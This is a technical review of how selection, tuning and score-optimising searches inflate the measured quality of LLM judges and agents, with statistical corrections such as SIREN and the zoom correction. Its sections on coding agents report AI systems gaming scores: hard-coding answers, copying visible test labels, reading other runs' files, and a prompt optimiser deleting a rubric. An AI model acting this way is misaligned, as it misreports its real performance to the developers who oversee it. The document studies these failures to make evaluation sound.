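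Even if the errors in the two scores are independent, a second score from the same judge can only help estimate that judge's average score for the answer. A judge that consistently overrates long answers will overrate a long winner again. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves that comparisons by a single judge cannot separate such a bias from real quality. In 48 sets of real judgements, every possible size of bias fitted the data equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons. The bias was strong in cheap judges and absent in frontier ones.

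Measuring the quality of the chosen answers therefore requires labels from another source for a random sample of those answers. Landesberg and Narayan designed a check for comparing models that is also suitable here. They use reference labels for one model's answers to correct the judge's scores, then label roughly 50 to 200 answers from each new model to see whether the corrected scores are still right on average. In their experiment, the correction held for three other systems but left the scores 0.31 too high, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a system instructed to be unhelpful. The winners of a best-of-N selection are also a new population, so a judge calibrated on ordinary answers needs the same check.

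### Protein search with a frozen evaluator

Best-of-N selection picks from answers that a model would have written anyway. A longer search builds each new proposal on the previous winners, so it can move far from the examples used to check the evaluator.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, illustrate this with green fluorescent protein, a jellyfish protein that glows. They trained an evaluator to predict brightness using sequences close to the natural one, froze it, and searched for sequences with high predicted brightness. As the search moved away from the training sequences, the predicted brightness of its selections rose to about 5.6, while their measured brightness fell to about 2.9.

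Liu and colleagues do not state the units, but researchers usually record these data as base-10 logarithms. On that scale, *Heterogeneity of the GFP fitness landscape and data-driven protein design* (Gonzalez Somermeyer, Fleiss and colleagues, 2022) reports 3.72 for the natural protein and 4.50 for the brightest of the four natural fluorescent proteins it compares. If Liu and colleagues used this scale, the evaluator predicted proteins about 75 times brighter than the natural one, when the real ones were six or seven times dimmer. A prediction of 5.6 is far above both values, so it should have raised suspicion without any new measurement.

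A held-out test on sequences near the natural protein could not have revealed this failure, because the evaluator may have been accurate there. Of the four causes of a falling score described at the start, this is closest to a change in the items, except that here the search causes the change. Unlike coding agents that exploit visible labels, the search needed only the evaluator's predictions. *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design* (Brookes, Park and Listgarten, 2019) reported the problem earlier, in models of the same protein trained without any sequences from the brightest 80% of the data. All of them were severely biased on those brighter sequences.

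### Updating the evaluator during the search

Janus, the system that Liu and colleagues propose, keeps revising its evaluators as the search moves. It is meant for design problems where a real test is slow or expensive, and it works roughly as follows:

1. A language model writes new candidate programs, starting from earlier ones that did well in real tests.
2. Several cheap evaluators, which are themselves programs written by a language model, predict how good each candidate is and whether it is valid.
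3. Janus picks a candidate for a real test by predicted quality, uncertainty and novelty. Occasionally it tests a new candidate without ranking it, in case all the evaluators are wrong about a whole type of design.
4. The result goes into an archive. Evaluators that recommended the candidate gain or lose influence over similar ones, depending on how it did.
5. After each batch of real results, Janus refits the evaluators and rescores the waiting candidates. From time to time, the language model also writes new evaluators.

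A candidate can become the new best, or a parent of later candidates, only after a real test. An evaluator's mistake can therefore waste a test or delay a good design, but it cannot make a bad design the new best.

Liu and colleagues tested Janus on battery charging, network traffic control, an optical component, a chemical reactor and deliveries of perishable goods. They compared it with a search that used the same number of real tests and no other evaluators. To reach 99% of that search's final improvement, Janus needed 59.1% fewer real tests on average. The reduction ranged from 17% on the optical component (40 tests instead of 48) to 83% on deliveries (5 instead of 29). Each figure is based on three runs per method. The five tasks did not include the protein problem, where the failure that motivated Janus occurred.

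The archive cannot give a fair estimate of an evaluator's quality, because Janus uses it both to fit the evaluators and to choose among them. Liu and colleagues therefore refitted the original evaluator and the most influential revised one on the same archive, then tested both on 40 later candidates that neither had seen. They used NDCG@3, on which a perfect ranking scores 1, to measure how well each evaluator's top three matched the true top three.

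| Task | Original evaluator | Revised evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Battery charging | 0.688 | 0.970 |
| Network traffic control | 0.000 | 0.694 |
| Optical component | 0.612 | 0.923 |

Both evaluators had the same data, so the improvement must come from the rewritten programs, not newer labels. The revised battery evaluator, for example, accounted for peak temperature and time spent at high charge. The later candidates came from the part of the search where the evaluator would be used next, so they are a more relevant test than a random sample of old ones. But a score based on three places in a list of 40 is imprecise, and Liu and colleagues report it for only three of the five tasks.

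Another experiment suggests that selecting evaluators for overall agreement can make their choices less useful. Janus normally selects evaluators mainly for how well they identify the best few candidates in the archive. When Liu and colleagues selected them for rank correlation over the whole archive instead, the final improvement fell from 656% to 405% on the optical component, but only from 6.0% to 5.8% on network traffic control. With three runs per version, the first drop is probably real, but the second could be chance.

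The "real tests" in these experiments were detailed simulations. On the delivery task, every program ran on the same 36 simulated episodes. Sharing episodes is reasonable for comparing two methods with the same budget, but an unbiased score for the winning program would require new ones.

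## Coding agents that optimise a visible score

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs programs on its own. If those files include the labelled items, the agent can raise its score without relying on chance. In the earlier example with 50 labels, choosing the best of 16 equally good judges adds about ten points on average. Copying the right answers for five misjudged items into the program adds ten points every time, and copying more can bring the score to 100%.

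Luck and copying are two ends of a continuum. Rules written for single errors fall between them, and the copying end is proxy gaming, where the agent stores answers or exploits a flaw in the scoring.

Most of the studies below are about programs other than evaluators. An agent that tunes a judge works the same way, keeping a change only if it improves the score, and a judge prompt can also contain copied answers, as worked examples or very narrow rules. The size of the effect may differ, because a program applies a stored answer exactly, while a language model may not follow its prompt as closely.

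### Two studies on Quran recitations

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) used a task from their app for memorising the Quran. A program receives an error-filled transcript of a recording and has to identify the recited verses, divide the transcript among them, and reject recordings that are not recitation. The score is the sum of the error rates for these three parts, so lower is better. Two coding agents, Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-5.5), started from a program that rejects everything, which scores 2.0. They had an hour or 30 experiments per run, and kept a change only if it improved the score.

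In the first study, the agents could see all 258 recordings, and each run was scored by the lowest error it reached on them. Over three runs each, Codex averaged 0.007 and Claude Code 0.078. All six runs arrived at the same basic algorithm. Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, with errors of 0.062 to 0.088. At that point Codex was only modestly ahead, at 0.026 to 0.044. Codex then continued and reduced its error further, partly by writing special cases for the remaining errors. Its final programs contained 19 to 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none. One Codex program looked up the answer to a single garbled transcript. The instructions did not forbid special cases, and the failure report listed the expected verses.

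For the second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues divided the recordings into 151 for development and 107 held-out ones. They removed the expected verses from the failure report, told both agents about the held-out set, and isolated each run from the others. They also fixed three hypotheses in advance:

1. Codex's inflation would be much larger than Claude Code's.
2. Codex's lead would shrink or reverse on the held-out recordings.
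3. Both agents would still improve greatly on the starting program.

Because lower scores are better here, inflation is the held-out error minus the development error.

| Run | Development error | Held-out error | Inflation | Inflation without the rejection part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Claude Code 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| Claude Code 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
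| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.543 | 0.043 |
| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.071 | 0.071 |

Askarbekuly and colleagues count the first hypothesis as confirmed, since inflation averaged 0.231 for Codex and 0.052 for Claude Code. But this difference comes almost entirely from one recording. Only two of the 107 held-out recordings were not recitation, so failing to reject one of them adds 0.5 to the error, and one Codex program did this. Without the rejection part, average inflation was about 0.06 for Codex and 0.05 for Claude Code.

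The second hypothesis was half right. Codex's lead disappeared on the full score, but Codex was still better on detection and splitting alone, with an average held-out error of 0.085 compared with 0.121. The third hypothesis held, because even the worst program had less than a third of the starting program's error.

None of the final programs in the second study contained verse numbers, but the inflation remained. Two of the Codex runs had held-out errors about ten times their development errors, even though their code looked general. The extra tuning that produced those very low development errors seems to have been harmless, but a team that reported them would have greatly overestimated the program's accuracy. The study cannot show which of the changes stopped the memorisation, since they all happened at once.

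The team used the held-out scores to help choose the Codex program now in its app, so that program's error of 0.079 is biased slightly low. The comparison with the old hand-built program, whose error was 0.760, also makes the new program look better because the old one missed one of the two rejections. Without the rejection part of the error, the new program's error is about a third of the old one's instead of a tenth.

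### Luck and specialisation in AgentSWE

Verse numbers in the code were easy to count in the Quran study, but it is usually harder to tell luck from specialisation. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked five coding agents to improve working AI agents on five benchmarks, for a total of 25 runs. Each coding agent had 10 to 50 development cases and could submit up to five versions. The software kept the version with the highest development score, then ran it and the starting version on 25 to 100 held-out cases from the same pool.

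The selected versions gained an average of 13.1 points on the development cases but 1.8 on the held-out cases, so the development scores overstated the gain by 11.3 points. Nine runs gained on the development cases and lost on the held-out ones. The average held-out gain came from a single benchmark, BrowseComp, whose questions require web research. The selected versions gained 16 points on BrowseComp, but on the other four benchmarks they were on average 1.8 points worse than the starting versions.

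Wang and colleagues found signs of both luck and specialisation. In 19 runs, the selected version led the runner-up by at most one solved development case, and eight of those were ties that went to the earliest version. A lead of one case is very weak evidence that a version is better. They also examined the code and logs and found versions specialised to the visible kinds of task in 14 runs. Specialisation was the main cause of failure in four of these runs, which account for 56 of the 125 held-out cases on which a new version did worse than the starting one.

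They do not estimate how much of the 11.3 points is luck, but the expected-maximum formula gives a rough idea. Suppose the five versions in a run were equally good, with success rates like those on the held-out cases. The best development score would then be too high by an average of about 11 points across the five benchmarks if errors were independent, and about 7 points if their correlation were 0.6. Luck could therefore account for most of the average overstatement.

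Lucky selection cannot account for the most extreme runs. On PinchBench, a set of office and research tasks, one coding agent wrote instructions for the kinds of task it had seen and used keywords to decide when to apply them. The new version gained 59.4 points on 20 development cases, far more than luck could produce, and lost 15.1 points on 40 held-out cases. A lucky choice among harmless versions would have left the held-out score roughly unchanged.

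However, single runs are hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues rescored each starting version in every run, and its scores on PinchBench had a standard deviation of 20.8 points. Independent attempts at the same 40 cases could produce a standard deviation of at most 8 points, so the conditions must also have changed between runs. Only five of the 25 runs differed significantly from the starting version; three were better and two were worse. Some of the nine apparent reversals are probably noise.

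A coding agent can also make real improvements by examining failures. In one BrowseComp run, the first version scored zero on all 50 development cases. The agent traced this to a missing authorisation header and restored it, and the final version raised the held-out score from 18 to 46.

### An optimiser that deleted the rubric

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a similar problem with an actual evaluator, a judge that rates code quality from 1 to 5. A language model repeatedly rewrote the judge's prompt and kept the version whose ratings came closest to the reference ratings.

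In an early trial, the optimiser replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the software filled in a 3 for every rating. Most reference ratings were close to 3, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the broken prompt was selected. Testing on held-out items would probably not have exposed the failure, because a constant 3 would do about as well on them. Calculating kappa would have exposed it, because kappa is zero for a judge that always gives the same rating.

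A later prompt exactly matched the reference ratings for 80% of the 15 code directories used in tuning, but for only 51.9% of all 54 in the benchmark. If its ratings of those 15 did not change, it matched about 41% of the other 39. Overfitting may not explain the whole drop, because engineers had rated the 15, while a model tuned to imitate the engineers had rated the 39.

Wahi also compared six versions of the prompt on all 54 directories. The best one asked for the reasons before the rating, and Wahi considers this the only change that worked. But the six versions matched between 23 and 28 of the 54 ratings, a spread of 9 percentage points, and six equally good prompts whose errors had a correlation of 0.6 would typically spread over about 11. The best version's lower average error, 0.57 compared with 0.67 for the original prompt, is somewhat better evidence. A fresh set of ratings for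 those two prompts would help to settle whether the change worked.

### Exposed and protected evaluators

*Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) directly measured what an optimiser gains by reading the evaluator. The task was to write a program that removes noise from signals, and the evaluator scored each program on five fixed signals. The evaluator's code contains the scoring rule and the recipe for the five signals. Three automated systems each completed three runs with access to this code and three without.

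The researchers then scored the final programs on 25 new signals of the same kinds and on 20 from a shifted distribution, with new kinds of signal and noise. The table gives the average score with an exposed evaluator minus the average with a protected one.

| System | Five original signals | New signals of the same kinds | Shifted signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | +0.129 | +0.104 | +0.066 |
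| CORAL, four agents | +0.081 | +0.040 | −0.020 |
| EvoTrias | +0.070 | +0.013 | −0.020 |
| Average | +0.093 | +0.052 | +0.009 |

Access to the code raised the original score by 0.093 on average. A little over half of this gain carried over to new signals of the same kinds, so some of what the systems learned was useful, at least for those kinds. On the shifted signals, the gain was only 0.009. One program written with access to the code tried to identify which of the five kinds of signal it had received, then applied settings tuned for that kind.

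With the evaluator protected, the programs averaged about 0.70 on all three sets of signals. The scores showed no visible inflation, even though the systems chose among many candidates using only five signals. In this task, nearly all the inflation came from reading the evaluator and very little from picking lucky candidates.

Differences of 0.02 in the table could easily be chance. In another experiment in the same paper, three protected EvoTrias runs averaged 0.760 on the original signals, compared with 0.733 here. The 0.093 is much too large to be explained this way.

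Exposure made almost no difference on a second task, finding the best way to pack 26 circles into a square. The evaluator scores that one arrangement, so the solution has no other cases to fail on. A judge is more like the noise filter, because its labelled items are only a sample of the items it will grade.

### Thirteen agents under pressure

The prompts in that experiment pointed the systems to the evaluator's code, but agents also use visible labels without such a prompt. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) ran 13 coding agents three times on each of 34 machine-learning tasks. The agents' files included labels for a public test set, while a private set stayed hidden. For up to 30 rounds, a scripted user reported the public score and demanded a better one.

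In 403 of the 1,326 runs, or 30%, an agent used the public labels to raise the score without improving the underlying method. (The paper's conclusion gives 462, but the rates it reports for each family of models fit 403.) The agents mostly copied the labels into their answers or trained on them. Agents that did better on the private sets exploited the labels more often (rank correlation 0.77 after five rounds). In a pilot with two agents, all ten runs reached 100% on the public set and averaged about 81% on the private one.

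On three of the tasks, four agents first exploited the labels in round 4 on average when the messages were harsh, and in round 20 when they were friendly. The friendly messages also led to better private scores. In another test, agents exploited the labels in all 12 runs with the standard instructions, in nine of 12 when the prompt described the labels as a held-out test set, and in one of 12 when it explicitly banned using them. An explicit ban is therefore well worth including, but one in 12 is compatible with a true exploitation rate as high as 38%.

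An agent that tunes a judge needs to read some labels to learn the experts' standard, so a complete ban on reading labels would not suit it. The ban should cover the labels used to choose between versions of the judge, and it is safer to give the agent no access to those.

Longer searches do not always increase gaming. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), the researchers repeatedly selected improved versions of a research agent, using a different signal from the one the agent optimised. On 38 tests outside the selection benchmark, later versions gamed their scores less often than earlier ones. It is unclear which of the changes was responsible.

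### What limits on access can prevent

Hiding items prevents an agent from copying their labels only if the agent cannot find those labels elsewhere. During early attempts at the second Quran study, a Codex run read another agent's unfinished program through a shared version history, and Claude Code twice saved notes for future runs. The instructions had not prohibited either action. Askarbekuly and colleagues discarded the contaminated runs and gave each new run a fresh copy of the files, without any version history or held-out recordings.

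Wahi had a similar leak with agents that review contracts. The agents found saved results from earlier tests and scored 100% on 47 cases, compared with 68.1% once they had no access to files. One case revealed the leak, because its label was a mistake that no sensible review would reproduce. Wahi now plants such cases. Developers could test a judge for the same kind of leak by giving ten items random pass or fail labels. A judge with no information about these labels would match nine or more only about 1% of the time.

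Hiding items does not help against a flaw in the scoring, such as the default rating of 3, or against shortcuts in the data. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) gives the example of always guessing the most frequent answer to math problems. Hidden tests also do not stop an agent from specialising to the visible ones. In *SpecBench* (2026), Claude Code passed nearly all the visible tests of its software under three search strategies, but its pass rate on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 points lower.

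An agent that can request scores on hidden items learns something about the labels from those scores. With enough requests, it could work out individual labels from changes in the score. Limiting the number of requests or returning less detail prevents this. Suppose an agent scores five versions on 100 hidden items and learns nothing else about them. By Li and Long's bound, the average inflation is at most 34 points if the agent receives the exact number correct each time, and at most 13 points if it learns only whether each version passed a fixed threshold. Actual inflation would usually be far lower, though even a few requests allow some selection.

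Scoring the held-out items only once, after the search has ended, completely removes selection on them, but a small set still gives an imprecise estimate, as the two non-recitation recordings showed. In Wahi's largest suite, a round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 development cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The held-out gain amounts to only two cases, although Wahi considers the result good evidence of generalisation.

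A single held-out score also doesn't show why performance dropped. Askarbekuly and colleagues found the memorised verses by searching the code, and Wang and colleagues identified specialised versions from the code and logs. Developers can check a tuned judge prompt in the same way, without using up held-out labels, by looking for rules and examples that fit only one labelled item.

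## Reporting the winner of a search: SIREN and statistical corrections

Reading a tuned prompt can reveal a memorised answer, but not how far to correct the score. A team that saved enough labels for one final test can report the result of that test. Statisticians have studied the harder case, in which the team used some or all of the labels to choose the winner.

Correcting a winner's score requires first deciding what the corrected number should describe. Suppose judge A scores 0.86 on the development set and judge B scores 0.81, while their true accuracies are 0.80 and 0.82. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which is about randomised experiments, presents three definitions of the winner's curse. One compares the winner's score with its own true performance, which gives a gap of six points here. Another compares it with the true performance of the best candidate, judge B, which gives four. A team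 about to deploy judge A needs the first definition. SIREN instead estimates the average performance of the whole procedure of tuning and choosing.

### How SIREN works

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, introduced SIREN in May and revised the paper in November. Their candidates are mostly prompts for answering multiple-choice questions, not evaluators, but the method would work the same way for pass-or-fail judge prompts. It has six steps:

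1. Run the search on its own small set of items. When it ends, freeze a shortlist of candidates, for example the top ten.
2. Take a separate pool of labelled items that the search never used, and score every shortlisted candidate on all of them.
3. Split the pool at random into two halves. Use the candidates' average scores on the first half to give each candidate a weight.
4. Average the candidates' scores on the second half, using those weights.
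5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new random splits, ten in all, and average the results.
6. Calculate how much each item contributed to the estimate, both through the scores and through the weights. Multiply each contribution by a random number from a bell curve and add them up. The spread of 2,000 such sums gives the confidence interval.

In the last step, each item gets one random number for all splits and candidates, because it affects all of them. This bootstrap needs no further model calls. On a typical simulated dataset, it took 7.5 milliseconds, compared with 281 milliseconds for resampling the items and repeating all the splits.

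SIREN still requires held-out labels, because the pool in step 2 must be labelled. Its advantage over a single split is that it can use every item for both selection and scoring, though never for both within the same split.

### A weighted average of the shortlist

The weights come from the softmax function. If candidate $k$ averages $S_k$ on the first half, its weight is

$$w_k = \frac{e^{S_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{S_j/\tau}}$$

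where $\tau$ is the temperature. A very low temperature gives nearly all the weight to the top scorer, and a high one spreads it evenly. The default is 1, which is very high for scores between 0 and 1. At that setting, a candidate that is always right gets only 2.7 times the weight of one that is always wrong.

Take two candidates that score 0.70 and 0.60 on both halves. Their weights are about 0.525 and 0.475, so SIREN reports

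$$0.525 \times 0.70 + 0.475 \times 0.60 \approx 0.652$$

A team would ship the candidate that scores 0.70, but the estimate is almost exactly 0.65, the average of the two candidates' scores. The estimate would be 0.673 at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.700 at 0.01.

When scores are close together, the estimate is roughly the shortlist's mean plus its variance divided by $\tau$. If ten candidates have true accuracies with a standard deviation of 3 points, SIREN's estimate at its default temperature is about 0.1 points above their average, while the best of the ten would typically be 4.6 points above it.

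Zhang and colleagues use softmax because it makes the confidence interval reliable. If they picked the top scorer on each split, one item could flip the choice between two close candidates, and the bootstrap would miss that variation. In their simulation with two candidates and 500 items, the hard choice produced 95% intervals that contained the right value as little as 89.8% of the time when the candidates were close in quality. With softmax weights, coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%. But they ran this simulation at a temperature of 0.1, so it does not justify a default of 1. Even the hard choice seems reasonable for a team that wants to evaluate the judge it is shipping, since an interval that is slightly too narrow is a smaller problem than an estimate of the wrong quantity.

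### Simulations with known answers

The best evidence for SIREN comes from simulations in which every candidate had the same true accuracy, about 0.60, and the pool had 500 items. Softmax weighting adds no error here, because a weighted average of equal accuracies is the same as the winner's accuracy. The highest score exceeded the true accuracy by 1.5 points with three candidates, 3.1 with ten and 4.0 with fifty, while SIREN's bias stayed within 0.4 points. In a similar simulation with fifty candidates, an ordinary 95% interval around the winner's score contained its true accuracy only 49.3% of the time.

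Zhang and colleagues also compared two equally good systems, one with fifty candidates and the other with three. Judged by highest score, the system with more candidates looked better in 94.0% of trials. The same bias can arise when developers compare prompt optimisers that had very different numbers of runs, as in the LinkedIn table of best runs. SIREN's intervals overlapped in every trial, so it never produced a false winner. Zhang and colleagues note that this is partly because requiring separate intervals is a stricter standard than comparing two scores.

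### Eleven models on MMLU-Pro

They then tested SIREN on the math and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. For each subject, they tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models with two search methods and four token budgets, for a total of 176 combinations. For each combination, they checked whether the tuned system was better than the untuned default and compared the result with a reference value.

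| Reported score | Average distance from the reference | Same decision as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score on the whole pool | 1.85 points | 109 of 176 |
| Winner of one half, scored on the other half | 1.67 points | 121 of 176 |
| The same over ten random splits, averaged | 1.30 points | 135 of 176 |
| SIREN | 0.24 points | 167 of 176 |

On this measure, reporting the highest score would have led to the wrong decision in 67 of 176 cases (38%). But the reference is SIREN's own weighted average, calculated from 100,000 random splits of the same table of scores instead of ten. It is not the tested performance of the prompt a team would ship, so SIREN's closeness to the reference shows mainly that ten splits are enough.

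For example, with Phi-3.5 on the math questions, using the smallest budget and random search, the untuned default scored 0.192 and SIREN's estimate was 0.174, so SIREN recommended the default. Choosing a winner on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half gave an average of 0.235 over ten splits. That is a proper held-out estimate of choosing the best prompt, and it is 4.3 points better than the default. The table nevertheless marks this method as wrong and SIREN as right, because random search had also put several poor prompts on the shortlist. A team that followed SIREN would probably have missed a real improvement.

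In the November revision, Zhang and colleagues state that the other methods' distances from the reference can reflect different reporting rules as well as errors, so they compare each method with its own target. The target for the highest score is the average performance of the candidates that would win on newly drawn samples of questions. The target for SIREN is the weighted average on such samples. Against these targets, the typical error was 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both gave the right decision in 165 of 176 cases. Most of the apparent advantage therefore came from a difference in what the two methods estimate.

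The winner's curse could have been larger than these figures suggest (0.22 points), because the calculation draws new samples from the observed table of scores and treats each candidate's average in that table as its true performance. It therefore cannot detect whether the winner's average is high by luck. One of the law experiments had 1,001 questions in the pool. With that many questions, the top score among ten equally good candidates with an accuracy of 0.30 and a correlation of 0.6 would be about 1.4 points too high. This is a rough upper limit, since real differences in quality would reduce the bias. Selection bias may well have been around a point, which is too small to account for gaps like the six points for Phi-3.5.

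Two smaller experiments used questions that had played no part in the estimate. In the first, Zhang and colleagues ran nested cross-validation on the law questions with 20 complete searches. SIREN's estimates averaged 32.69%, the same weighted averages were 32.03% on untouched questions, and the returned prompts scored 32.38%. In the second, with ten searches, the weighted averages were 34.40% and the returned prompts scored 35.20%. The shortlists here seem to have contained prompts of similar quality, so it made little difference which quantity SIREN estimated. Zhang and colleagues say that the intervals are too wide to show that the two agree within a point.

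SIREN is also less precise with few labels. On a set of programming problems with only 64 tasks in the pool, it typically differed from the reference by 1.4 points and agreed with the reference's decision about 70% of the time.

SIREN is best suited to comparing tuning methods or budgets, where nobody is deploying one particular prompt. Someone choosing a judge could keep the random splits and lower the temperature, or test the chosen judge on the whole pool if the choice was already final.

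### Subtracting the expected luck

If no labels are left, a team can estimate the bias and subtract it. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (McLatchie and Vehtari, 2023) does this for statistical models chosen by cross-validation. Like the earlier example of 16 judges, the method uses the expected value of the largest of several random draws. It needs only the scores the search has already produced, and it takes seconds or minutes, whereas a single search can take hours and nested cross-validation far longer.

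McLatchie and Vehtari don't recommend correcting every result. They call the bias negligible if it is small compared with the standard error of the winner's score, and there is almost no bias when one candidate is far ahead. Picking the higher scorer of two equally good, independent judges gives an expected bias of 0.56 standard errors, and picking the highest of 16 gives 1.77, so a typical prompt search would need the correction. They also provide a check for cases where their assumptions may fail, and recommend a more computationally intensive method for those cases.

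Subtracting the same amount from every score makes the report more accurate but does not change which candidate wins. *Valuing Winners* likewise predicts that uncorrected scores will work well for choosing a candidate, since they use all the data for that purpose.

The correction covers only luck in choosing, so it subtracts too little if the developers fitted later prompts to the errors of earlier ones.

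### How many prompts really compete

To use the formula, a team has to know how many independent draws its search is equivalent to. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026), an August preprint, measured this for pools of 105 to 111 prompts. It tested the prompts with two small language models and recorded which items each prompt got right. The prompts classified short texts, for example by sentiment. They were not judge prompts, but a pass-or-fail judge prompt is also a classifier. With 100 prompts and 100 development items, the winner's score was up to 8.8 points too high.

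The whole pool of prompts behaved like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent draws, according to two different estimates. Correcting for the full number of prompts subtracted far too much and was worse than not correcting at all. Correcting for the smaller number gave a mean squared error no higher than that of any alternative tested, including splitting the development set and a bootstrap.

The preprint's abstract is also wrong to say that real pools of prompts have more bias than independent candidates, if the number of prompts and the standard error of each score stay the same. Correlated prompts share much of their chance error, and the shared part adds nothing to the bias on fresh items in Hu and Tang's overstatement formula. The preprint's own results support the conclusion that correlation reduces the bias, because a correction based on the full number of prompts could not overshoot so badly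 if real pools had more bias than independent ones.

The count of 1.5 to 3.5 independent prompts also doesn't fit the inflation of 8.8 points that the preprint measured. With 100 items, the standard error of a score is at most 5 points, so the best of 3.5 independent prompts would score at most about 4.7 points too high on average, just over half of the measured inflation.

The likely explanation is that the effective number depends on the formula. One of the preprint's two estimates is the participation ratio, which summarises how many separate patterns of right and wrong answers a pool contains. For $K$ prompts whose errors all have correlation $\rho$, it equals

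$$\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho^2}$$

With 108 prompts, a ratio of 3.5 means a correlation of about 0.53. By the earlier $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ rule, the highest score among 100 equally good prompts with that correlation would be $2.51 \times \sqrt{0.47} \approx 1.72$ standard errors too high. With 100 items, that is at most 8.6 points, which is close to the measured figure. A bias of 1.72 standard errors corresponds to choosing among 14 or 15 independent prompts rather than 3.5.

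The small number, 3.5, could still work well in the preprint's own correction, which uses an extreme-value bound rather than the expected maximum. That bound is usually $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard errors, which for 100 items is 7.9 points at $N = 3.5$ and 15 points at $N = 100$. A team that put 3.5 into the expected-maximum formula instead would correct too little. It is simpler to calculate the average correlation $\rho$ between the prompts from their stored verdicts and use $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ with the full number of prompts.

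The preprint also found that prompts written by a language model were less diverse than hand-written prompts or paraphrases, but the difference may come largely from the sizes of the groups. The effective number divided by the number of prompts was 0.017 to 0.041 for the language-model prompts and 0.14 to 0.24 for the other two groups. An effective number cannot be lower than one, so a ratio of 0.017 means that a language model wrote at least 59 of the prompts, which leaves at most 52 for the other two groups together. A group of seven prompts would have a ratio of at least 0.14 even if the prompts were nearly identical.

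The preprint's most useful finding for judges may be that resampling a stored table of verdicts reproduced the bias of a real evolutionary prompt search on all three tasks tested. A team could therefore estimate the bias of future searches without running them. The preprint also used its tables to decide how to divide a fixed number of model calls between more prompts and more items. It found that nearly all the calls should go to more items when accuracy was already near its ceiling, but that trying more prompts was justified when a task had room for improvement.

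### The zoom correction

A team that needs an interval instead of a single corrected number can use the Bonferroni correction, the simplest valid method. It divides the permitted 5% error probability equally among the candidates. There is then at least a 95% chance that every candidate's interval contains its true score, so the winner's interval is valid whichever candidate wins. This is true for any correlation between the scores, because the chance that at least one interval misses is at most the sum of the separate chances. With 16 candidates, each interval extends 2.96 standard errors in each direction instead of 1.96.

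Bonferroni makes the interval wider for every candidate tried, including ones that never had a chance of winning. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, avoid this with the zoom correction, which concentrates on the serious competitors. Their simpler version finds the lower end of the interval as follows:

1. Calculate the Bonferroni half-width $r$ for all the candidates.
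2. Look at the lowest-scoring candidate. If it is no more than $4r$ below the winner, stop and use $r$.
3. Otherwise, remove that candidate. Subtract a small amount from the 5% to allow for the chance that its low score was just bad luck.
4. Recalculate $r$ for the remaining candidates and return to step 2.

The upper end works in a similar way, but a candidate drops out once it is more than $2r$ behind.

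Suppose a team scores 16 judge prompts on 1,000 labels. The winner scores 0.85, three others are within two points of it, and the remaining twelve score 0.60. Each score has a standard error of at most 1.58 points, so the Bonferroni half-width for 16 prompts is 4.7 points. The twelve weak prompts are 25 points behind, more than four times that half-width, and removing them uses less than a hundredth of the permitted error probability. With four prompts left, the half-width is 3.9 points, and the winner's interval runs from about 0.81 to 0.89. Ignoring the search would give a half-width of 3.1 points.

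With 100 labels, the same team would gain nothing from the zoom correction. The Bonferroni half-width would be 14.8 points, and a prompt would have to score 59 points below the winner to be excluded from the calculation of the lower limit. For most judges with small development sets, the zoom correction therefore gives the same lower limit as Bonferroni.

Zrnic and Fithian have a more precise version that uses the joint distribution of the errors, if it is known. A team can estimate the correlations from the judges' verdicts on shared items, and this would shorten the interval. Zrnic and Fithian also say that an older "hybrid" method by Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey is typically the most powerful when the covariances are known and the errors are normally distributed.

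Both versions assume that each candidate's score is unbiased before selection. This assumption fails when a developer or language model writes prompts after reading the labelled items. The interval is also built around the winner's inflated score. It can extend further below that score than above it, but its midpoint is not a corrected estimate.

By the same calculation, any candidate within $2r$ of the winner might truly be the best. Zrnic and Fithian applied this to Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers from language models. At 90% confidence, six models could have had the highest true win rate, compared with nine under the simple correction. With 100 labels and 16 judge prompts, any prompt within about 30 points of the winner could still be the best.

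Comparing candidates item by item is more precise because the noise they share cancels out. *The Leaderboard Lottery* uses this kind of paired comparison to produce a set of plausible winners. On data calibrated to a public leaderboard of language models, the reported winner was truly the best only 0 to 58% of the time, while the set contained the best model at least 95% of the time. A report on a tuned judge could also list the other plausible winners, especially if one of them is cheaper to run.

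### A worked report for one judge

Consider an invented example. A team has 250 answers with pass or fail labels from an expert, all drawn from the same week of traffic. Before writing any prompts, it randomly assigns 100 to development and 150 to a final test. Its report could look like this:

| Entry | Report |
|---|---|
| Candidates tried | 24 prompts in six rounds, including abandoned ones, all with the same model and settings |
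| Uses of the 100 development labels | Developers read the errors after every round, copied four items into the prompt as examples, and kept the prompt with the highest score |
| Uses of the 150 held-out labels | One scoring of the starting and final prompts, after freezing both |
| Development score | Final prompt 88%, starting prompt 71% |
| Held-out score | 120 of 150, or 80% (95% interval 73% to 86%); kappa 0.50 |
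| Starting prompt on the same 150 items | 108 of 150, or 72%; kappa 0.25 |
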